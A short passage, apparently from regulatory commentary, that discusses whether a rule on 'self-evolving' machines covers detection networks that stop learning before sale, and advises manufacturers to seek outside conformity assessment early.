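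It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes networks that stop learning before they go on sale, as most detection networks do. A manufacturer could argue that it does not, in which case the rule would not cover most of the detectors now under development. A manufacturer who relies on that argument and turns out to be wrong will have sold machines without a mandatory assessment, so it is safer to involve an outside body from the start.
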